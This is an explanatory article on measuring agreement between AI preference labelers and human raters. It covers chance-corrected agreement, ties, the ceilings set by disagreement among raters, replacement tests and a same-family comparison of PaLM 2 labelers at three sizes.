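# How often AI preference labelers of different sizes agree with human raters

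## What it means for an AI labeler to agree with a human

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same request is better. Developers train and test chat assistants on large collections of these labels. People used to supply nearly all of them, but now developers often give a language model the request and both responses and use its choice as the label. A model used this way is called an AI labeler. The usual check is agreement, the share of comparisons on which the AI labeler and a human reference choose the same response.

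### What the labels train

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, lay out the standard pipeline. Developers first train a preference model (also called a reward model), which gives a response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. For each labeled pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training pushes down the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

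where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The developers then train the policy, the model that will actually answer users, to produce responses with high scores. With human labels the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With AI labels it is RLAIF. Some developers skip the preference model and adjust the policy directly on the pairs, which is what Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) did in *Human or Synthetic?*. Either way, the policy learns whatever the labels reward, mistakes included.

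The same kind of prompt is also used for evaluation, where a model decides which of two finished systems answered better. An AI labeler used this way is called a judge, and it may also score single answers.

The main reason to replace human raters is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of summaries cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices, even with the model reading every pair twice. The gap has since widened. Banerjee and colleagues put a human-labeled pair at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, and the synthetic price includes writing the conversation and both responses as well as labeling them.

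It is harder to measure what a developer loses by using AI labels instead of human ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Two people often disagree about a pair of responses, but many of their errors cancel over thousands of labels. An AI labeler biased toward long answers, for example, will repeat that error, so collecting more labels from it will not remove the bias. A raw agreement rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

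### Parameter count, and what comes along with it

The size of a language model is its parameter count, the number of internal values that training adjusts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examined open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Some large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they process, so they have a total count and a smaller active count. Li found that the total count is the better predictor of how many obscure facts a model can recall. It is unknown whether it is also the better predictor of how well a model compares two summaries.

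The developers of the best-known commercial models do not publish parameter counts. Li's method, which infers size from factual recall, is uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. Any plot of agreement against size that includes GPT-4 or Claude therefore relies on rough estimates of their sizes.

Even when parameter counts are public, two models of different sizes rarely differ only in size. The larger one was usually trained on different data or released in a different year. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the best capability per parameter among open models doubles about every 3.3 months, so a new model can match one twice its size released about three months earlier. Li argues that this holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions but not for stored facts, which take up capacity however good the training is. Labeling plausibly draws on both,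 since spotting an incoherent summary is a skill and catching a wrong date may require knowing the right one.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with human votes on pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from April 2025, matched the human votes 81.0% of the time. Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger model from a year earlier, matched them 80.3% of the time.

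Another factor is instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that does what a prompt asks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores out of 10 that GPT-4 gave to models' answers. The untuned LLaMA model scored 2.74 with 7 billion parameters and 2.61 with 13 billion. Vicuna-13B, the larger of these models after tuning on user conversations, scored 6.39, so tuning mattered far more here than nearly doubling the model's size. These scores measure how well the models answered questions, not how well they judged answers, but an AI labeler also has to follow a prompt.

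The cleanest evidence about size therefore comes from a same-family comparison: models from one developer and one generation that differ mainly in parameter count.

### One label, step by step

Lee and colleagues, for example, had an AI labeler compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The prompt starts with instructions to answer "1" or "2". The longer version of these instructions also defines a good summary by its coherence, accuracy and coverage. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the post, Summary 1 and Summary 2, and ends with "Preferred Summary=".

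A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to 1. In an invented example, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.70 and 0.30. If summary A was shown first, it gets 0.70.

The researchers then swap the summaries and run the prompt again to account for position bias, which is models' tendency to choose a response because of where it appears. Suppose the second pass gives 0.55 for "1" and 0.45 for "2". Summary A is now number 2, so it gets 0.45.

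| Pass | Shown first | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Swapped order | B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | | 0.575 |

The average for A is 0.575, against 0.425 for B, so the final choice is A. In both passes, the model favored the response shown first, so a label from a single pass would have depended on the order. Averaging picks the response that the model favored more strongly when it was shown first. Lee and colleagues train the preference model on the averaged probabilities, but to measure agreement they round them to a choice of A.

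The researchers can also ask the model to explain which summary is better and paste its explanation into the prompt before reading the two probabilities.

Other studies do this differently, in ways that can change the verdict. Most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not reveal token probabilities, so the judges have to write out their verdicts. Zheng and colleagues also ran each pair in both orders, but they declared a winner only if the same response won both times, and otherwise called a tie. The example above would be a tie under that rule. Banerjee and colleagues drew 32 verdicts per pair, with the responses in random order, and took the majority.

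The output format alone can greatly change an AI labeler's verdicts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a test on 500 items that kept the judge, prompt, temperature and random seed fixed and changed only the output format, from a structured JSON object to a single bare token. The two sets of verdicts matched on 47.2% of items. The verdict moved from A to B in 146 cases and from B to A in 3. So the name and size of a model do not fully specify an AI labeler.

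### Counting matches, and correcting for luck

Write $a_i$ for the AI labeler's choice on comparison $i$ and $h_i$ for the human reference's choice. Over $N$ comparisons,

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i=h_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With 100 comparisons and 78 matches, agreement is 78%.

A coin would have scored about 50%, though, so 78% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

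$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each side. If both raters pick each side half the time, they agree by chance with probability $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$, so an observed agreement of 0.78 gives a kappa of $(0.78-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.56$. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

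The same percentage agreement gives a lower kappa when both raters favor the same side. Suppose one response in each pair always comes from a new model and the other from an old one, and both raters pick the new model's response 80% of the time. They would then agree by chance $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ of the time, so 78% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.31. Banerjee and colleagues report a higher percentage agreement but a lower kappa between two AI judges (84%, 0.44) than between two people on the same task (80%, 0.58). These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 71% for the AI judges and 52% for the people. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed with one another 78% of the time, with a kappa (in a version for several raters) of 0.39.

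Kappa does not correct for the uncertainty that comes with small samples. If an AI labeler matches human raters on 78 of 100 comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. That is enough to hide a difference between two neighboring model sizes or make one appear where none exists. With the 3,000 or more comparisons per task that Lee and colleagues used, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points.

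### What ties do to the score

Many studies let raters call a tie, which lowers the agreement expected by chance from 50% to 33% if all answers are equally likely. Including ties also lowers measured agreement. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human votes 66% of the time with ties included, and 85% of the time when they kept only the comparisons in which neither GPT-4 nor the human had called a tie.

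The lower chance level explains only part of that jump. Corrected for chance with the kappa formula, 66% becomes about 0.49 and 85% becomes 0.70, so the score still rises. The rest of the jump comes from dropping comparisons that were disproportionately hard, which left 859 of 1,343 votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two anonymous models, are concentrated among closely matched models, and concluded that scores without ties are best-case estimates. Zheng and colleagues also record a tie when a judge contradicts itself after the order changes. Dropping ties therefore removes some of the judge's own failures, and it removes more of them for a judge with more position bias.

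The same judgments can look mediocre or excellent depending on how agreement is measured. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an AI judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese reached kappas of 0.63 to 0.66 with ties included, but picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time with ties excluded.

Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but most likely the percentage also leaves out ties that the kappa includes. Correcting 85% for chance alone would give a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement is one half, or 0.78 if it is one third. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 requires raw agreement of about 65%, which is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

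### Which human?

The human label for each pair may come from a single rater, as it does in the data Lee and colleagues used, so it reflects that person's mistakes and quirks. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which the rater had expressed high confidence, which removes close calls much as dropping ties does.

A majority reference is the choice made by most of several raters. Individual quirks partly cancel, so a majority is easier to match than a single person. This can also make an AI labeler look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support conversations and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40 on the hardest quality to judge. Two AI judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the experts' ratings. The paper cautions that this does not make the AI judges better than the experts, because averaging had already removed some of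 the noise present when one expert is compared with the other.

An expert reference uses raters trained in the subject, whose preferences differ from those of lay raters. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 compare two answers to each of 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4 agreed with dietitians 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%, but with lay users 80%. The experts penalized harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 overlooked, and GPT-4 tended to reward detail for its own sake. With only 25 questions per field, a single question shifts the agreement rate by four percentage points, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. In a larger sample, *Whose Gold?* also found that three AI judges all agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts' majority on the same items.

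For this reason, scores against different references cannot go on one curve. If a small model scored 64% against dietitians and a large model scored 80% against lay users, agreement would appear to rise with model size, even though GPT-4 alone can produce both scores. A size effect is only visible when the reference, the tie rule and the set of comparisons are the same for every model size.

The remaining questions are at what labeler size, if any, agreement stops rising, and how the level it reaches compares with human-human agreement. Human-human agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response.

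## How disagreement among human raters limits the agreement score

People who compare the same two responses often choose differently, so no AI labeler can match all of their choices. The ceiling is the highest agreement any labeler could reach with a given set of human labels. It is usually higher than the agreement between human raters, which is why an AI labeler can appear to outdo people.

### The best possible labeler

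Suppose a share $p$ of all raters prefers response A on some item and the rest prefer B. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If a fraction $p$ of human raters prefer A, an AI labeler that answers A matches a random rater with probability $p$, and one that answers B matches with probability $1-p$. The labeler maximizes its expected agreement by giving the more popular answer, which matches with probability $\max(p,1-p)$.

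If 80% of raters prefer the majority response on every item ($p = 0.8$), two random raters agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). The best possible labeler always picks the majority response, so it matches a random rater 80% of the time. It scores 12 points higher than a human rater would because human raters pick the minority response one time in five.

The gap between the best labeler and a human rater grows if the reference is the majority vote of three raters. If each rater independently chooses A 80% of the time, the majority vote is A with probability $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$. The best labeler always chooses A, so it matches the majority 89.6% of the time. A fourth person, who also chooses A 80% of the time, matches it with probability $0.8\times0.896+0.2\times0.104$, or 73.8%.

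| Human reference ($p=0.8$ on every item) | Best labeler | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 80.0% |

Both columns rise as the panel grows, although nobody's judgment has improved. An AI labeler's score against a majority should therefore be reported with a human score against a majority. The usual choice is leave-one-out agreement, which is how often one rater matches the majority of the other raters of the same item. The rater is left out because their own vote would raise their agreement with the majority. With three raters and $p=0.8$, each rater agrees 84% of the time with a majority that includes their own vote.

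A labeler can exceed human-human agreement without understanding the task any better than people do. In the example, any labeler that picks the popular response more than 80% of the time will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. The raters who chose B lower human-human agreement even if they read both responses carefully and prefer short answers.

### Estimating the ceiling from human-human agreement

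In real data, $p$ varies from item to item, and one or two votes per item are too few to measure it. Researchers often know only the average human-human agreement, $H$, which is enough to bound the ceiling.

Let $q=\max(p,1-p)$ be the share of raters on the popular side of an item. The best labeler matches a rater with probability $q$, and two raters agree with probability $h=q^2+(1-q)^2$. The difference is

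$$q-h=(1-q)(2q-1),$$

which is never negative, because $q$ lies between one half and 1. The ceiling is therefore at least $H$. For the upper bound, solving for $q$ gives $q=(1+\sqrt{2h-1})/2$. This function is concave, so its average over items cannot exceed its value at the average $h$. The ceiling $C$ against a single rater therefore satisfies

$$H\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2H-1}}{2}.$$

With $H$ at 68%, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if raters split four to one on every item. It is 68% if they are unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the other 64%, because even the best labeler can match a rater only half the time on the split items. Determining which case is closer to the truth requires several votes per item.

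The derivation assumes two options and no ties. It also assumes that raters vote independently and are interchangeable, meaning the labeler has no information about whose vote will serve as the reference. If a few people with stable tastes labeled the whole dataset, a labeler that could identify each of them might exceed this ceiling.

The MT-Bench votes allow a rough check of the formula. Zheng and colleagues compared individual votes on first-turn questions with the majority vote and found 90% agreement without ties (81% with them), which they treat as the upper bound for GPT-4. Human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time without ties, so the formula puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%. The 90% figure is probably a little high because each vote also counts toward the majority it is compared with.

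According to the same appendix, human-human agreement can understate how well people do compared with a model. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs matches, so human agreement on this item is 1/3. A model that votes A matches two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3.

Part of that gap comes from having only three votes. If two thirds of a large population preferred A, two new raters would agree 56% of the time and the best labeler would match a rater 67% of the time, a gap of 11 points instead of 33. The model in the example also happens to side with the majority of those three votes. If it had voted B, it would have scored only 1/3.

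### How noisy labels flatten a size curve

Disagreement among raters also hides differences between labelers. Suppose every item has an underlying preferred response, which human labels match 80% of the time. A labeler picks that response with probability $a$, and its errors are independent of the human ones. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.2+0.6a.$$

If human raters pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, and a labeler's errors are independent of theirs, even a perfect labeler will show only 80% agreement. A small labeler that is right 60% of the time will show 56% agreement, and a large one that is right 90% of the time will show 74%. A 30-point improvement in accuracy therefore raises the agreement score by only 18 points.

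This kind of noise shrinks every difference by the same factor. A steady rise in agreement therefore still appears as a rise, but a slow one can be impossible to tell from a plateau. A true gain of two points between neighboring model sizes would appear as 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error even with 3,000 comparisons. Detecting that gain reliably takes almost three times as many comparisons as it would with perfect labels.

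When agreement levels off, it can mean that the labelers have reached the limit set by the human labels or that they are still making mistakes. In this example, the limit is 80%, and labelers that level off at 74% still get one item in ten wrong. Without an estimate of the limit, the two cases are easy to confuse.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the raters and the labeler make errors independently. If a confident answer that contains a mistake fools both, they agree and are both wrong. A larger model that catches the mistake would get a lower agreement score even though its label is more accurate.

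### Mistakes or differences in taste

When one rater in five disagrees with the majority, the limit on the agreement score is the same whether that rater was careless or had a different preference. Better instructions and more votes per item reduce errors from carelessness. But if the disagreement is about taste, the majority label is wrong for a fifth of people, and more labeling won't change that.

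Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied individual raters' votes in two datasets that include many real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. The raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

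They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below overlap.

| Some causes of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
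| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a particular person could want either. The remaining categories mostly concern refusals, where raters disagreed over whether a model should refuse or how it should word the refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

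That is good evidence that not all disagreement is carelessness, but it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, and they often disagreed about them too. When three of them labeled the same fresh pairs, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. One person might also choose differently on different days between a long and a short answer of similar quality. Asking the same raters twice would separate stable preferences from passing ones.

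Zhang and colleagues trained several preference models on these labels, starting from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models favored one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote instead of the majority. An AI labeler that reports only a winner also leaves out whether raters are likely to disagree.

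### Predicting the individual rater

If disagreement reflects stable tastes, a model that knows a rater's earlier choices should be able to agree with that rater more often than is possible for a labeler that treats all raters alike. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained raters and 4,200 judgments of how helpful or harmless chatbot responses were. Raters could choose either response or "neutral", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

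The researchers prompted four language models with up to eight of a rater's earlier judgments. Some prompts also included the rater's spoken explanations, recorded afterward while the rater watched a replay of the session. With no information about the rater, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 48.2% of judgments on harmlessness and 50.0% on helpfulness. With eight judgments and their explanations, it correctly predicted 58.1% and 55.8%. The 9.9-point gain on harmlessness is the best figure for the recommended setup. Across all models and prompt types, personal examples added an average of only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

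He and colleagues also tried worked examples from other raters, since any examples might help a model understand the task. The models scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with a rater's own examples than with other raters', so they had learned a little about the individual.

The clearest test is the 20% to 23% of judgments in which a rater disagreed with the majority. A predictor that always gives the majority label gets all of these wrong. The personalized models got 36% to 37% of them right, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three labels. Over all judgments, their accuracy did not differ significantly on either task from that of a rule that always predicts the rater's most frequent label.

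Among the ten people who rated both helpfulness and harmlessness, those who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of the apparent disagreement about responses may therefore be disagreement about when to call a tie.

He and colleagues did not ask raters to repeat their judgments, so nobody knows how high a perfect personalized predictor could have scored. For now, these methods give little reason to expect that learning who the rater is will let AI labelers exceed the limit set by disagreement among raters.

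### Separating systematic gaps from scatter

A labeler that scores below the ceiling may be making unpredictable errors, or it may differ from human raters in a consistent way that a developer can correct. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical model called Bridge to find these consistent differences.

Bridge assumes that each comparison has a hidden score $Z^h$ for how strongly people favor response B. In the case without ties, a person chooses B with probability $\sigma(Z^h-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the preference-model loss. The judge works from a different score,

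$$Z^l=\beta Z^h+\gamma^\top X.$$

$X$ lists measurable features of the responses, such as the difference in their lengths, their formatting or their tone. $\beta$ measures how strongly the judge responds to what people value, and each entry of $\gamma$ measures how much a feature moves the judge beyond its effect on people. If people and the judge prefer long answers equally, the entry for length can be zero. Removing the judge's preference for length would then make it agree less with people.

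Nobody observes $Z^h$, so the researchers start with the probabilities of the judge's verdicts, which they get either directly from the judge or by running it many times. They convert these probabilities into $Z^l$, then find the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict a set of human labels. They use standard statistical tests to determine which entries of $\gamma$ differ from zero. The fitted model can also correct new verdicts without retraining the judge.

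Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six judges on Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a benchmark that scores single answers. The corrected judgments matched human ratings more often and better estimated how people would split. The method improved predictions even with $\gamma$ set to zero, when it only rescales the judge's confidence.

Bridge has one human score per comparison, so it treats the minority's votes as random variation around a shared preference. It can bring a judge closer to the highest agreement possible with an average rater, but it cannot represent two groups of people with different preferences.

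### Can the model take a rater's place?

Since no labeler can reach 100%, it makes more sense to ask whether a model represents a group of raters as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the left-out rater.
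2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the rater's. This proportion is the model's advantage probability. Calculate the rater's advantage probability in the same way, so that ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's advantage probability is higher than the rater's minus a margin $\varepsilon$. The margin allows for the higher cost of people. The researchers set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
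4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters against whom the model succeeded. The model passes if this is at least one half.

Calderon and colleagues also average a model's advantage probabilities over all raters to compare models. They prove that a model that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect score of 1, which is consistent with the ceiling derived above.

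This average is easy to misread because ties count in the model's favor. With two options and a large panel, the model scores lower than a left-out rater only when it picks the minority option and the rater picks the majority option. If the model were replaced by another person, that would happen with probability $q(1-q)$ on each item, which averages $(1-H)/2$. An ordinary person would therefore have an advantage probability of $(1+H)/2$, which is at least 75%. Three-person panels favor the model even more, because when they split two to one, the model gets full credit whichever option it picks.

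Calderon and colleagues tested whether six models could replace human raters on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time but did not win against any of the three experts in the main test. Similar agreement rates were not enough to show statistically that the model could replace the experts, even with a margin of 0.2 in its favor.

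*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to study persuasive writing. It had 288 people choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged ten pairs from a pool of 50, which gives about 58 votes per pair. GPT-5-mini matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. The model's average advantage probability was 0.841.

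The 16-point gap overstates the model's lead, because the model's 72% measures agreement with the majority, while the human 56% measures agreement with a single person. With $H$ at 56%, the bounds imply that a typical participant matched the popular choice between 56% and 67% of the time, which puts the model's lead over that person between 5 and 16 points. The 72% is 36 of only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. The advantage probability needs a similar adjustment, because another participant would have scored about 0.78. GPT-5-mini was still probably better than most participants at picking the popular argument.

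Calderon and colleagues note that inconsistent raters usually make their test harder to pass, because it is unclear whether the model or a human rater represents the group better. But a researcher could make a model look good by deliberately choosing weak raters for the comparison. They therefore recommend always reporting how well the raters agree with each other.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every item, a condition large preference datasets rarely meet. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one label with the model's. It compares the all-human panel with the one that includes the model using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. By default, the model passes if the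 test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

In simulations, models that gave random labels began to pass the test for replacing a human rater when alpha, the measure of agreement among the human raters, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In the plastics study, Bamberger and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.118. The raters agreed so little about which argument was better that being able to replace one of them is not a demanding standard.

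Passing is more informative when a correct answer exists. One of the image datasets has known correct labels, which human raters matched 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on this dataset, and nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of cases with the default prompt and in 47.3% when the researchers chose the best prompt for each case.

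These results also include a small comparison of model sizes on MultiPref, where panels of three people had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemma 3 lowered alpha to 0.14 at 4 billion parameters and 0.25 at 12 billion. Qwen 3 lowered it to 0.19 at 8 billion and 0.26 at 14 billion. In both families, the larger model reduced agreement less. The smaller of two Llama models did better, with 0.20 at 3 billion parameters compared with 0.12 at 8 billion, but it belongs to a later release. Of the 11 models, only Gemini 3.7 Flash (0.30) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.33) raised alpha above the human level.

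## A controlled size comparison of PaLM 2 labelers judging summaries

Lee and colleagues ran an early comparison of different-sized labelers from the same model family, PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023. Although the models are long out of date, the experiment is still useful because the researchers also trained policies on labels from the largest and the smallest labeler, which shows how much a gap in agreement affected the trained policies.

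### Agreement at three sizes

The labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts from a public dataset of about 92,000 pairs. A human rater had scored each pair from 1 (certain that one summary is better) to 9 (certain that the other is). Lee and colleagues took a random 15% of the training pairs and kept only those rated 1, 2, 8 or 9. This filter removed roughly three quarters of the sample and left 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons.

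All three labelers got the longer version of the prompt, with the explanation step and both orders averaged.

| Labeler | Agreement with the human rater | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | ±1.6 points |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | ±1.5 points |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | ±1.4 points |

The margins of error assume 3,500 comparisons, which gives L a standard error of $\sqrt{0.78\times0.22/3500}$, or about 0.7 points. Sampling error does not explain the ranking, because the 4.2-point gap between S and L is about four times its standard error, and the 11.1-point gap between XS and S is about ten times its standard error.

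But the prompt may have favored the largest model, L. Lee and colleagues used the prompt that had worked best for L, which requires the labeler to write an explanation before choosing. A small model that writes poor explanations might have done better with a simpler prompt.

### How large the models were

Google has not published PaLM 2's parameter counts. The launch announcement, *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023), lists four sizes, from smallest to largest: Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) matches these names to the labels that Google's researchers use, with Gecko as XXS, Otter as XS, Bison as S and Unicorn as L. According to TechCrunch, Ghahramani told reporters at the launch that parameter count was not a useful way to think about what a model can do.

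The sizes of PaLM 2 S and XS are unknown, because the public clues about size concern PaLM 2 as a whole. Google describes it as smaller than its predecessor, PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* cites reports of 340 billion, presumably for the largest version.

The models may also differ in more than size. Engadget's *Google unveils its multilingual, code-generating PaLM 2 language model* quotes Ghahramani as saying that Google "distilled" PaLM 2 into a family of models. Distillation normally means training a small model to imitate a larger one. If Ghahramani meant that, Google trained the smaller models differently from the largest.

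Agreement rose 11.1 points from XS to S but only 4.2 points from S to L. It seems to level off as the models grow, but we can't confirm this without parameter counts, because it depends on how much the models differ in size. The table below uses 340 billion parameters for L and two invented sets of sizes for XS and S.

| Invented sizes (XS, S, L) | Gain per doubling, XS to S | Gain per doubling, S to L |
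|---|---|---|
| 3.4, 34 and 340 billion | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 10.6, 170 and 340 billion | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |

The same three agreement scores give opposite trends depending on which set of model sizes is used. With the first set, each doubling of size raises agreement less than half as much at the top of the range as at the bottom, while with the second set it raises agreement more at the top.

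Knowing the models' true sizes would show how quickly agreement rises with size across them, but not whether it levels off. Agreement was still rising at the largest size, and identifying a plateau takes at least two large models with about the same score. Lee and colleagues suggest that labelers larger than L might produce even better labels. Their results are equally compatible with that and with L being close to the limit.

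### How much of the gap is position bias

Lee and colleagues also showed each labeler the two summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position each time, and therefore a different summary.

| Labeler | Chose the same position in both orders | Position it usually favored in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second (99% of cases) |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) |
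| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First (94%) |

A labeler choosing at random would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs, so XS did worse than chance on this measure, and it almost always favored the second position. Size affected the direction of the bias as well as its strength, with L leaning toward the first position and the smaller models toward the second.

The paper does not give accuracy separately for these pairs, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose that averaging the two orders turns every same-position pair into a coin flip, which is right half the time. If a share $b$ of pairs is of this kind and overall agreement is $A$, agreement on the remaining pairs is

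$$\frac{A-0.5\,b}{1-b}.$$

For XS this is $(0.627-0.28)/0.44$, or 79%, compared with 80% for S and 84% for L. On this assumption, XS and S agreed with human raters almost equally often when they chose the same summary in both orders. If XS had shown as little position bias as S, it would have scored about 72.8%, closing 10.1 of the 11.1 points between them. Position bias would explain much less of the gap between S and L, since giving S the same bias rate as L would close only 0.9 of the 4.2 points.

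The result for XS depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption, which is probably too pessimistic. Even when a labeler favors the same position twice, averaging its two judgments selects the summary it favored more strongly, which may well be the right choice more than half the time.

| Assumed accuracy on same-position pairs | XS on other pairs | S on other pairs | L on other pairs | Points XS would gain with S's bias rate |
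|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 80% | 84% | 10.1 |
| 55% | 73% | 79% | 83% | 6.1 |
| 60% | 66% | 77% | 82% | 2.1 |

If the averaged labels were right 60% of the time on these pairs, position bias would account for about a fifth of the gap between XS and S, and most of the gap would come from XS being worse at telling good summaries from bad ones.

The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. A labeler that can't tell which summary is better has little to go on except position, so some position bias may come from weak judgment. The pairs XS judged consistently are also probably easier than average, which would make its 79% less impressive than a similar score from S on a much larger share of the pairs.

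There is better evidence that XS was large enough for the task. Sidahmed and colleagues trained PaLM 2 preference models of different sizes on human labels for Reddit summaries. These models score each summary separately, so the order of a pair cannot affect the scores. XS picked the human-preferred summary 78.1% of the time and S 78.7%, a gap of 0.6 points, compared with 11.1 when the models were prompted. Even XXS reached 75.4%. XS therefore had enough parameters to predict the raters' choices about as well as S, but prompting it did not achieve that accuracy. Training on human labels also teaches a model what these particular raters like, so the results do not show that position bias was the main problem.

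### Whether the largest labeler matched human raters

Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% for L with a human agreement rate of 73% to 77% and conclude that the labeler performs well in absolute terms. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who collected the dataset, reported the human range in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). That range is based on different people and different pairs of summaries from those used for the AI score.

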